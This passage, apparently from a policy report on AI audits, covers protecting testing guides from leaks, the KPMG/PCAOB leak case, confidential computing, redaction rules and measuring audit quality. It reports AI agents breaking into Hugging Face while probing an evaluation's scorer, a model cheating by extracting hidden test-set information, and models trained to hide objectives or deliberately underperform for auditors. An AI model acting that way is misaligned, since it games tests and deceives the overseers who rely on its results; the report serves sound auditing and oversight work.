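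Dividing the guide by subject also helps, because any one reader can then leak only one part instead of the whole guide. Suppose that 200 readers are split into ten groups of 20, and each group sees only its own part. The chance of at least one leak during the year is still 87 per cent, but each part has an 82 per cent chance of staying secret, so on average about eight of the ten parts do.

Replacing an edition sooner protects it as well as limiting its readership does. If the authors replace the attack methods every three months, an edition with 20 readers has about a 95 per cent chance of staying confidential until it is replaced, and one with 200 readers has about a 60 per cent chance.

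In the model, all readers are equally likely to leak, but somebody applying for a job at a developer has more to gain from leaking than somebody about to retire. The model also treats leaks as independent, which is wrong if all the readers use the same server. If that server has a separate 5 per cent yearly chance of a breach, the chance that the guide with 20 readers stays secret falls from 82 to 78 per cent. That chance can't then exceed 95 per cent, however few readers there are.

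Finally, *n* should count everyone who has seen material that still matters, including system administrators and people who have left. Former readers will remember the best tricks even after the owner closes their accounts. If a team of 20 replaces five members a year, 40 people will have read some version of the guide after four years.

### Marked copies, reading rooms, logs and versions

The next control is to make each reader's copy slightly different, so that the owner can trace a leaked page. The mark can be a visible name across the page or a small variation in spacing or wording. Visible marks discourage casual forwarding, which may be their main benefit. Hidden marks can be found by two readers who compare copies, and varying the wording is risky in technical instructions. Either kind of mark shows only whose copy leaked, and that reader may have leaked it deliberately, been careless,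 or had the file stolen.

Marks are useless against someone who retypes a page or describes it over the phone. A secure reading room makes copying harder because readers leave their phones outside and use a computer with no internet connection or printer. This suits live test items, which only a few people need to see. Attack methods are harder to confine to a room because testers want the instructions beside them as they work and may be in another country. A locked-down laptop is a reasonable compromise for the methods tier, although a reader can still photograph the screen.

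Access logs record who opened which page and when. Someone who reads them can notice a staff member downloading whole chapters in their last week at work, though the logs do not prevent a leak. Hurel and colleagues also recommend passwords that expire automatically, checks for unused accounts, and a checklist for departing staff. These measures are cheap compared with a reading room. The logs need protection from developers, because a sudden rise in reading about biological tests would suggest what the next audit will cover.

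Version control ensures that auditors use the current advice, and it lets the owner trace who received a version that later leaked. The owner should withdraw old copies but keep one in an archive, so that someone reviewing an audit two years later can tell whether the auditor ignored good advice or followed bad advice. This mostly adds administrative work, although an auditor who loses access to an old version halfway through a test may have to repeat part of the test.

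### The KPMG leak

In a well-documented case from accounting, confidential inspection plans reached the firm being inspected. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audits of companies listed in the United States, keeps secret which audits it will inspect until it notifies the audit firm. In its 2013 inspections, it found deficiencies in 23 of 50 audits by KPMG. To improve its results, KPMG hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected it.

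KPMG later admitted the facts in *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Before leaving the PCAOB in April 2015, Sweet copied confidential files to his office computer, and on his last day he moved them to a personal hard drive. The files included the list of KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect that year, the focus of each inspection, the selection criteria, and inspection guides and manuals. He gave the list to his new superiors at KPMG and described the selection process to a consultant the firm had hired to predict future inspections.

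Sweet's friend Cynthia Holder sent him another confidential document before she left the PCAOB and joined KPMG too. In March 2016 Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB inspector who had just missed a promotion, phoned Holder and read her the names of 13 KPMG clients due for inspection. KPMG's policy gave auditors 45 days after signing a report to finish assembling their files. KPMG staff used that time to review the audit files for seven banks on the list and suggest revisions.

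Early in 2017, Wada passed on a list of 47 planned inspections. One of Sweet's superiors, David Middendorf, called it "too good not to use". Sweet then warned a KPMG partner about a coming inspection in a way that made the partner suspect a leak. The partner's concerns reached the firm's management, which told the PCAOB. By then, almost two years had passed since Sweet copied the files.

Vetting would probably have failed to stop the scheme, since all three were professional inspectors whom the PCAOB had reason to trust. The PCAOB could not have used marked copies to trace a list that Wada read over the phone. A review of the access logs might have caught Sweet's copying before he left. A strict need-to-know rule might have stopped Wada in 2016, when his job was to inspect a different audit firm. A colleague's suspicion eventually exposed the scheme, so a guide's owner should give people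 a safe way to report suspicions.

The leak model's assumption that readers leak independently also fails here. Sweet recommended Holder for a job at KPMG, and Holder received the lists from Wada, so one dishonest reader led to two more. KPMG was hiring the people who had the information it wanted. Frontier developers pay well and recruit from the same small group of experts as auditors do, so leaks through hiring are probably the most realistic threat to an AI testing guide.

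KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered staff cheating on internal training exams, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its ethics controls (SEC, *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data*, 2019). The SEC had already brought civil charges against six accountants, and federal prosecutors had brought criminal charges (SEC, *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data*, 2018). The PCAOB (2022) later censured the former head of KPMG's audit practice and fined him $100,000 for failing to supervise the staff involved.

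The criminal cases collapsed after a federal appeals court held in a separate case in 2022 that confidential regulatory information is not "property" under the wire fraud statute. The government then conceded that its trial evidence had not shown the PCAOB's information to be property, as King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* explains. Courts threw out the convictions of the four people who had pleaded guilty, and the government dropped the charges against Wada and Middendorf, whom a jury had convicted. Holder had already served eight months in prison when a court threw out her convictions, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024).

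The owner of a government testing guide should therefore not count on fraud law to deter leaks. Congress could make disclosure a specific offence, and the owner could bar leakers from future audits. A private owner might be in a stronger position, because American courts have long treated a business's confidential information as property.

#### Replacing exposed material

After discovering the leak, the PCAOB inspected KPMG's audits of ten more banks to replace those whose names KPMG had received in advance. KPMG's original 2016 results had contained no criticism of how it audited banks' general allowances for loan losses, a longstanding weakness. In the replacement inspections, the PCAOB found deficiencies in this work at six of the ten banks. These were different banks, so the comparison is not exact, but it strongly suggests that the original results had made KPMG look better than it was.

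The owner of an AI testing guide needs a similar reserve of unused test items. When an item leaks, auditors can switch to a replacement and repeat any recent test that relied on the old one. If the item is an attack method, the owner should also tell the developers whose models may be vulnerable, because attackers may now have it. The reserve is expensive because experts have to write questions that may sit unused for a year. Waiting for proof of a leak before using the replacements would still be a mistake, given how long Sweet's leak went unnoticed.

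Auditors can also use some reserve items in ordinary audits to look for unreported leaks, much as ARC Prize compares scores on its public and semi-private tasks. If a model's safeguards block nearly all the old requests but far fewer new ones of similar difficulty, the owner should investigate, though the gap alone would not prove a leak.

### Keeping tests from the developer

Bank regulators have a well-established way to test a bank without warning the staff who defend it. Under the Bank of England's CBEST scheme and the European Central Bank's TIBER-EU framework, hired specialists try to break into a bank's live systems using the methods that current intelligence suggests real attackers would use. Anyone can read the frameworks, including the roles and stages of a test, but only a few people know about each test. A small control team at the bank arranges it without telling the defenders,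 and can stop it. The attack stage of a TIBER-EU test lasts at least 12 weeks, and afterwards the defenders review the test with the testers.

A developer could set up a similar control team for an AI audit. Its members would know the test dates and could stop the test if the model began to affect real systems, but they would not tell the people who train the model or adjust its safeguards. The bank schemes also combine a detailed public framework with secret tests. Most of their secrets are specific to one bank and need to be kept for months, which is much easier than protecting a standing collection of attack methods for years.

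In an AI audit, the developer can log the prompts it receives, which is a further problem that bank tests don't have. The usual remedy is an unlogged session, in which the developer promises not to record prompts or answers. This is cheap and needs no new technology, but the auditor normally cannot check that the developer kept this promise.

Developers also have good reasons to keep logs. A dishonest evaluator could use an unlogged session to collect dangerous answers, or to gather enough output to train a copy of the model. Hurel and colleagues therefore include session logging and review among their controls against model theft. As a compromise, the developer could record only the time and volume of use, while an independent party holds encrypted transcripts that it could open if either side had evidence of misconduct. ARC Prize refused to run its tests on Fable 5 because of data retention,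 which suggests that the parties should agree on logging before the audit starts.

#### Confidential computing

Confidential computing can replace part of the developer's promise with a technical check. The test runs inside an *enclave*, a protected area of a computer that encrypts data in memory so that even the machine's operator should not be able to read it. Both sides first agree on the software that will run. The hardware then produces a signed record of what has been loaded, a step called attestation. If the record matches the agreed software, the developer's system releases the key to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and the auditor's system releases the key to the test items. The enclave runs the test and sends out only the results both sides have agreed to release.

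*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes Google's trial of this approach. Two outside teams tested a Gemini Flash-Lite model: AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, which supplied the software that coordinated the test.

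The trial shows that the method works on a commercial model, though a fairly small one. It ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators had to trust the company under test not to tamper with the machines. Researchers with physical access to the hardware have broken several kinds of enclave, and a data centre's owner has that access. An auditor should therefore prefer a data centre that neither side controls.

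Estimates of the overhead from running a model in an enclave vary widely. The think tank Pour Demain measured an overhead of 33 to 38 per cent, according to Tinfoil (2026), which sells the enclave system used in the test. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia H200 chips, with software that let evaluators examine the model's internal activity. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) found that an enclave added less than 1 per cent to response times for a 32-billion-parameter model with long inputs.

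The two tests differed in model size, hardware and workload, so neither figure is a general estimate of the overhead of confidentiality. If Pour Demain's overhead means longer running time, four days of computing would take a little over five. The delay would matter in a rushed audit, but less in adversarial testing, where people spend much of the time reading answers and thinking of the next prompt.

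An enclave is more useful if auditors can also examine the model's internals. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that prompts and answers alone can miss risks, but developers fear that deeper access would expose trade secrets. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that gives evaluators measurements of the model's internal activity without the raw weights, plus a checkpoint that limits what leaves the enclave. The checkpoint is necessary because a dishonest evaluator could hide pieces of the model in apparent test results. But a developer that controls the checkpoint may learn about the tests from the results it approves.

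Confidential computing is also a poor fit for some safeguard tests. A developer may protect a model with separate filters and staff who look for suspicious accounts. The filters can run inside the enclave, but the staff can't investigate prompts they aren't allowed to see. For the claim about novices and biological weapons, an auditor could test the model and filters in an enclave, then test the account monitoring separately with prompts that don't need to stay secret.

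### Keeping the guide from the model

A model has to process a test item to answer it, so no enclave can hide the item from the model. The auditor can only control what information about the rest of the test reaches the model and what the model retains afterwards.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR reported in August that the agents seemed to focus mainly on how the evaluation's scorer worked. Auditors should therefore keep the guide, the scoring software and the answer key on machines that the model cannot reach. Where possible, they should grade the model's responses after the session ends. This slows the work slightly and makes tests that need instant feedback harder to run.

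A model without saved memory retains nothing from a session unless the developer trains on the transcript. Keeping test items from future versions of the model therefore depends on keeping them from the developer. Agents that can save files also need a clean environment for each run, because notes left by one run may help the next.

Auditors could easily leak the guide by pasting a page into a chatbot to get a summary. If the chatbot belongs to the developer under test, that developer receives part of the guide. Handling rules should forbid this, and auditors should be given an approved model on a private machine, because busy people will ignore the ban if they have no alternative. The guide's owner can also put a unique string of characters on every page. Developers can use the string to filter stray copies out of training data, and a model that reproduces it was probably trained on part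 of the guide. The string does not help if somebody has paraphrased the page.

A model can recognise a test even if the guide stays secret, because an artificial-looking scenario alone can make it suspicious. GPT-5.5 often showed signs of suspecting that it was being tested during Apollo Research's alignment test. Auditors can address this problem by making tests more realistic, but not by controlling the guide more tightly.

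### Auditors' notes and staff movement

Developers want to limit what auditors write down and where they work next. An auditor may study one company's unreleased model and later a competitor's, and either company might want to hire someone who has seen both. Notes add to the risk because they can be lost or stolen. Hurel and colleagues list possible contract terms, including non-compete clauses covering intellectual property and duties to destroy data. The KPMG leak supports the developers' concern, since Sweet took documents and knowledge to his new employer.

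The July text of the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill on AI audits, is largely consistent with this argument for the annual compliance audits in section 4. It lets a developer restrict auditors' note-taking, stop them from copying, keeping or removing materials, and require them to read documents on its premises. Section 5, which covers continuing assessments of the largest developers, is stricter with developers. It requires security rules to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and it requires the assessment report to describe any material limit on scope, access or information. Section 4 contains neither requirement, so an auditor could work under severe restrictions without readers finding out.

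Auditors reply that without notes they cannot show how they reached a conclusion, and nobody else can check it. American financial auditors must document their work well enough for an experienced auditor unconnected to the job to understand it, and they keep the records for seven years. Section 5 similarly requires both the developer and the IVO to keep the unredacted report and its supporting materials for at least five years, which would be hard to reconcile with a ban on keeping notes. Section 4 requires only the developer to keep the full report, so the developer could end up with the only complete record of its own audit.

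The auditors have the better argument on notes. A developer can protect its secrets by keeping the notes on an encrypted computer at its offices, with the auditor holding the key. The developer could also check for trade secrets in anything the auditor wants to take away, within a short deadline, and the report could record any disagreement. The auditor should keep its copy of the guide elsewhere. The bill's access provisions let developers restrict auditors but don't limit what a developer may record about an auditor's tests. Trahan's revision could add such a limit.

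The developers have a stronger case on staff movement, but non-compete clauses are a crude solution. Few people can test frontier models well, and fewer would take the job if it barred them from working for other developers afterwards. Auditors also do better work when they have seen how several companies' safeguards fail. Many of the large developers are based in California, where most employee non-compete agreements are void.

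A narrower rule would let a tester who has read the guide's attack methods join a developer immediately, but bar them from working on the safeguards those methods target until the methods expire. With a three-month review cycle, the wait would usually be short. But the new employer would have to enforce the rule against its own interest, and KPMG's managers did the opposite.

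## Reporting findings without publishing attack methods

An auditor who keeps attack methods secret still has to publish enough detail for outsiders to judge how thorough the search was and how serious any weaknesses are. Most of that detail is of little use to an attacker.

### What the public report should contain

For each finding, the report should state:

- the exact claim that the auditor tested
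- the version of the model and its safeguards, with the dates of testing
- the testers' access, including anything they asked for and did not get
- their hours, skills, tools and computing budget
- the number of trials and what counted as a trial
- the result, with a range of uncertainty
- the limits of the test
- the edition of the guide and any departures from it
- the number, length and kind of redactions, and who asked for them

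Reports can easily overlook which version of a model was tested. After AISI found its general attack on GPT-5.5, OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. But AISI could not run the tests it needed to check the final safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). AISI's evidence therefore covers an earlier configuration, and readers have only OpenAI's account of the one that customers received. A report that named the model only as "GPT-5.5" would hide which configuration AISI tested.

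The limits stated in a report should include whatever the testers had no time to examine. In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs predicted that such a small team would leave some things unreviewed, and that no press release would mention them. Listing the systems and records that nobody opened would address his complaint without revealing any technique.

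A count of redactions is hard to interpret without their length, since one redaction can cover a sentence or thirty pages.

### A vague finding and a useful one

Suppose testers defeat the safeguards in the running example about novices and biological weapons. A cautious auditor might publish only this:

> Testing identified some weaknesses in the model's biological safeguards, which the developer is addressing.

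The sentence is safe to publish and nearly worthless. It would be just as true if an expert had extracted one mildly helpful answer after a month as it would if any teenager could get detailed instructions in five minutes. Here is a better version, with invented figures:

> The developer claims that its safeguards stop people without biology training from getting serious help with a biological weapon. We tested version 4.1 of the model, with the safeguards in use on March 9, and found that they do not. Four specialists in attacking AI models worked a total of 160 hours through ordinary customer accounts and found a working method after 70 hours. We gave written instructions to six people without biology training, and five of them got past the safeguards within 15 minutes. We then tried the method once on each of 200 harmful requests that the specialists had not used to develop it. The model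 gave serious help with 62 of them (31 per cent; 95 per cent interval, 25 to 38 per cent). It refused all 200 when we asked directly. The guide recommends 200 hours of attack, but the release date left time for only 160, so we may have missed easier methods. We did not test the developer's monitoring of suspicious accounts. The developer changed the safeguards on March 20, and we have not tested the new version. We removed two passages, six pages in total, which describe the method and quote dangerous answers. The developer did not ask for either removal. Both passages are in the confidential annex, and we will review them for release on July 1.

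Readers can now see that the weakness is serious, because novices can use it quickly, and that the repair is unproven. Attackers learn that a method exists and that specialists needed about 70 hours to find it. This could encourage them to look for it, which is a good reason to give the developer a short time to make repairs before publication. The report leaves out anything that would narrow the search, such as the language of the prompts or the filter that failed.

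The review date keeps the annex from becoming permanent by default. Software security has settled on fixed deadlines, which are getting shorter. From January 2027, Anthropic will generally wait 30 days after a patch becomes available, down from 45, before publishing full details of the software flaws it finds, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). The company says other people's models are increasingly likely to find the same flaws.

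Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that Google's bug-hunting team no longer waits 30 days after a fix before disclosing a bug. The team argues that a patch already shows attackers where the flaw is, so the delay may only give users a false sense of secrecy. That argument is weaker for a hosted AI model, because attackers can't take its new safeguards apart the way they can a software patch.

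### Three reports from 2026

METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It tried to measure the model's time horizon, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR (2026) usually counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours (95 per cent interval: 5 to 40 hours). Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR published all three results and said that none was a robust measurement.

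This reports the uncertainty very well. A single figure of 11.3 hours would have looked precise but depended almost entirely on a scoring decision. METR also explained what it meant by cheating. In one example, the model put code in its interim submissions to reveal information about a hidden test set. Readers can agree that this is cheating without seeing the code.

METR was less open about the basis for its main conclusion, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It relied partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, which it did not publish. It also did not report staff hours or the number of attempts at each task. OpenAI had supplied a "Codex harness setup guide for third-party assessors" (a harness is the software that lets a model use tools). METR disclosed that the guide existed but not whether its testers followed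 it.

METR and Redwood Research's August report investigated an incident, the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, so it had no trials to count. According to Reuters, the investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit. They also disclosed that they had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports.

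The same two organisations tested the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents and published a summary on October 22. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad account, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Hugging Face attack | OpenAI's monitoring system |
|---|---|---|---|
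| Version or period | Final model, plus a "railfree" version | The July incident | The system up to July 21 |
| Access | The models, their raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire | Transcripts, with gaps until the last visit | Internal code, documents and some technical staff |
| Effort | Not stated | Three researchers, six days on site | Two researchers, July 21 to August 11 |
| Stated limits | Cheating made the measurement unreliable | AI agents did much of the analysis | The evaluators had not verified OpenAI's repairs |
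| Withheld | Benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared | Information that OpenAI considered non-public | Most of the 61-page report |
| Disclosure about OpenAI's review | OpenAI could block some conclusions but changed none | OpenAI made redactions, and its feedback affected emphasis and tone | The evaluators could not independently disclose redactions |

The last row shows the largest difference. In June, METR told readers that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the evaluation should not count as robust formal oversight. Readers of the October summary had no such warning. If evaluators can't disclose a redaction, readers can't tell whether it covers a line of computer code or an important finding. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

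The Hugging Face report is somewhere in between. METR and Redwood stood by their conclusions and said that, apart from the edits to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, they had lost nothing important. But emphasis and tone affect how alarmed a reader feels, and judging those edits would require the earlier draft.

### Public text and confidential annex

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, includes a formal version of the two-part report. At least every six months, a licensed auditor (an IVO) would send its full assessment to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. Simultaneous delivery is a useful protection because the government would have the original before the developer removed anything.

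Section 5 lets the public version redact information, or omit what is in a confidential annex, only as far as "reasonably necessary" to protect one of six things:

- trade secrets
- cybersecurity
- the developer's risk-prevention mechanisms
- public safety
- national security
- personal privacy

The public version must describe what kind of material was redacted or omitted and justify removing it. For the invented finding above, a description such as "Four pages giving step-by-step instructions for defeating the biological safeguards, withheld for public safety" would be much more informative than a black rectangle marked "confidential."

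Of the grounds for redaction, "risk-prevention mechanisms" is the most open to abuse. Every safeguard is a risk-prevention mechanism, so a developer could redact a safeguard's failure rate by arguing that publishing it makes the safeguard easier to defeat. The exception would then remove the findings that the public most needs. Under a more sensible reading, developers could redact the details of how a safeguard works but not the fact that it failed. The bill allows the Under Secretary to issue regulations that set standards for justifying redactions, and those regulations would be a good place to make this distinction.

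The Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could request a review of any redaction they think is too broad. The Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide and could read the unredacted report in private. A redaction challenged on the day of publication could therefore stay in place for 60 days after the developer received the report, a third of the way to the next report.

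The auditor, journalists and competing developers could not request a review, so an IVO whose main finding had been redacted would have to persuade an official to act. The bill doesn't specify what happens when the Under Secretary rules against a redaction. But the published copy has to comply with the redaction rules, and breaches of the publication requirement carry penalties of up to $1 million a day, so a developer would have a strong reason to restore the text.

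The bill has a more serious gap when a finding goes out of date. If an IVO decides that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid, it must tell the Under Secretary and the developer within seven days. But the publication rule covers only the regular reports, so a developer could leave the old finding on its website until the next one. Congress could close this gap by applying the publication rule to these notices too.

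The annual compliance audits in section 4 have looser redaction rules. Developers could redact on similar grounds, but without the "reasonably necessary" limit or a procedure for disputes. They would still have to describe and justify each redaction and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. These reports would be more informative in one respect, because they must list the people who carried out the audit and any conflicts of interest. Neither section expressly requires reports to include the number of trials or the hours spent on attacks, although the Under Secretary could add both requirements by regulation.

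Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large developers to publish reports of their annual audits. Its law closely follows the definitions and structure of California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 53 doesn't require audits, but it lets developers redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. Developers must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the removed text for five years. If Illinois treats audit reports the same way, its rules will resemble section 4 of the federal bill more than section 5, and a reader who suspects an excessive redaction will have no official review to rely on.

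### Who controls publication

No American statute yet governs these reports, so what evaluators can publish depends on their contracts. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters then reported, citing two people familiar with the negotiations, that as of October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed.

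Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions, although the October summary of its monitoring system did not meet that standard.

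The evaluators had set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter, which more than 200 researchers signed. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. But at least one evaluator, METR, called it "very reasonable" for developers to review reports for accidental disclosure of sensitive intellectual property.

Reporting is harder when the same fact is both a trade secret and evidence of risk. For example, the rule a company uses to choose which conversations to monitor may be valuable to competitors, and it may also explain why the company misses dangerous ones. An evaluator can often withhold the rule and publish the share of dangerous conversations that the company's monitoring missed. But if the company can redact that number too, it controls the conclusion in practice, even if the contract promises editorial independence.

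#### The November terms

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes protocols for disputes, publication and responsible disclosure periods. The evaluators have also published some of their own terms.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce has editorial control over its report. OpenAI can read the report in advance and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and will publish a list of the access it requested and which requests OpenAI declined. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings,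 and disagreements over redactions can be taken to it. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but part of the wider organisation.

Transluce also agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is severe because a company may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it, and Transluce will study at least one such model. The public could learn nothing about that model from the report, however alarming the results. OpenAI's older contract excerpts had a narrower rule, under which a model's outputs were confidential only if the model was still unreleased at the proposed publication date.

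Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request them simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency", as essential to the agreement.

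Apollo accepted an unusual condition that it can't publish what employees tell it in interviews unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This could prevent a false rumour from becoming an official finding, but it also lets OpenAI keep an employee's warning out of the report. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance can't speak substantively with the evaluators until OpenAI has been told, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with something embarrassing to report may reasonably decide to keep quiet.

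OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired were unconvinced, arguing that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide whatever it wants, thezvi reports. They have a grievance against OpenAI, but they also worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation and know how such negotiations work.

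These terms are still better than those for the October summary, because Apollo and Transluce can tell readers when a redaction has weakened their reports. But the terms do not remove the pressure on evaluators to keep a developer happy. METR and Redwood admitted that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the Hugging Face report. An evaluator can feel that pressure even with full editorial control, because the developer decides whether to invite it back.

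### Proving that the test set did not change

A reader who can't see the test items might suspect that the auditor swapped some after seeing the results. A *hash*, a short code calculated from a file, can rule this out because almost any change to the file produces a completely different code. Under SHA-256, a widely used method, the hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3. With a full stop added to the sentence, it begins ef537f25.

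Suppose an auditor has 300 test items for the biological safeguards. On March 2, before testing, the auditor puts the items and the scoring rule in one file, adds a long random string, and calculates the file's hash. The auditor then publishes the 64-character hash in a place where the auditor can't alter or backdate it later. Testing runs from March 9 to March 20. On April 1, the auditor gives the file to a government reviewer, who recalculates the hash. If it matches the published one, the reviewer can be confident that the items and scoring rule haven't changed since March 2.

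The random string keeps outsiders from guessing the contents. Without it, someone who suspected a short file contained a particular question could hash that question and compare the codes. The auditor can't practically cheat by preparing two different files with the same hash, because the best known general method would take about 2^128 attempts, far more than all the world's computers could make.

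The auditor can also hash each item separately, with its own random string, and publish all 300 hashes. When it retires harmless items, it can release them for anyone to check while keeping the dangerous ones secret. For dangerous items, the public still has to trust the reviewer who sees the file.

A matching hash proves very little else about the audit:

- It does not show that the items were any good or that they measured the claim.
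- It does not show that the auditor ran every item, used the stated version of the model or reported the answers honestly.
- It does not show that the developer had never seen the items. The auditor could have emailed them to the company on March 1.
- It does not rule out several secret test sets. An auditor could publish hashes of five files and later reveal only the one with the most convenient results.

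A public register that gives each audit one numbered entry would deal with the last problem. Test logs can help with the second, particularly if the auditor publishes a hash of the log at the end of each day, which makes later edits detectable. Daily hashes also suit adversarial testing, where the attackers invent their prompts as they go and have no fixed set to commit to in advance. A dishonest auditor could still falsify a day's log before calculating its hash.

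## Measuring the quality of an audit

An auditor can follow a guide exactly and still miss the most serious problem. Suppose an auditor testing the claim about novices and biological weapons spends the recommended 200 hours attacking the safeguards, runs every family of test, records each departure and finds nothing. The developer also supplies a few business customers with a version that has a looser filter, but nobody at the company mentions it and the guide has no instruction to ask. A reviewer who compared the audit with the guide would find no fault, but a novice with access to one of those customers' products could still get serious help with a weapon.

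Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error*, in which the auditor's findings are accurate for the part examined but not for the company as a whole. The looser filter is one example, and they describe others. A developer may change a setting after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may help with them once it is connected to other tools. A company may secure its public product well but leave the computers that store the model's weights exposed.

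The quality of an audit has at least three parts. *Compliance* is how far the auditor followed the guide or justified departures from it. *Detection* is the share of real flaws the auditor found. The *false-alarm rate* is how often the auditor reported a problem that wasn't there. Compliance is easy to check, but nobody has a complete list of a real model's flaws, so people can only estimate detection. They can do this by reading the auditor's working papers, planting flaws for the auditor to find, having a second team audit the same model, or comparing the audit with later incidents.

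### Reading the working papers

Working papers are the records behind an audit report, such as test logs, graders' notes and reasons for decisions. They let a reviewer check whether the auditor did the work, whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and whether the report left out an inconvenient result recorded in the logs. PCAOB inspectors review financial audits this way.

The closest AI equivalent to a review of an outside auditor's papers is METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR a version with five passages it had redacted from the public one, so METR could judge parts of the argument that other readers could not see. But that report was a developer's assessment of itself, and reviewing an outside auditor's papers would also require the auditor's raw logs.

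Working papers record only what the auditor looked at, so they would not show the looser filter. An auditor who expects a review can also tidy the file first, as KPMG's staff tried to do with the audits they knew the PCAOB would inspect.

### Planting flaws

To measure directly how well auditors detect misbehaviour, somebody has to know in advance what they should find. Researchers can arrange this by training a model to misbehave in a particular way and giving it to auditors who don't know what the misbehaviour is. They call such a model a *model organism*, after the animals that biologists study in laboratories.

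In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded it, and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective. The result was encouraging, but it concerned a single model, and the teams could not repeat the exercise once they knew the answer.

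Automated auditors avoid that difficulty because they can start each run without memory of the last. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three AI auditing agents that the company built and tested on models with planted problems. The agents uncovered a model's hidden goal, and Anthropic began using them to help audit its Claude 4 models.

#### Telling bad models from good ones

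A fair test of auditors has to include some normal models, because an auditor who reports a problem with every model will never miss a bad one. The UK's AISI ran such a test, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025). One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests of ability. The other three did not, although two of those had odd habits meant to confuse the auditors.

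The auditing team had three or four people and 160 person-hours. It classified one of the five models correctly, which is worse than the two or three expected from tossing a coin. The team thought each normal model was more than 90 per cent likely to be underperforming, and the only model it would have cleared for use was one of the two that were actually underperforming. Given another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

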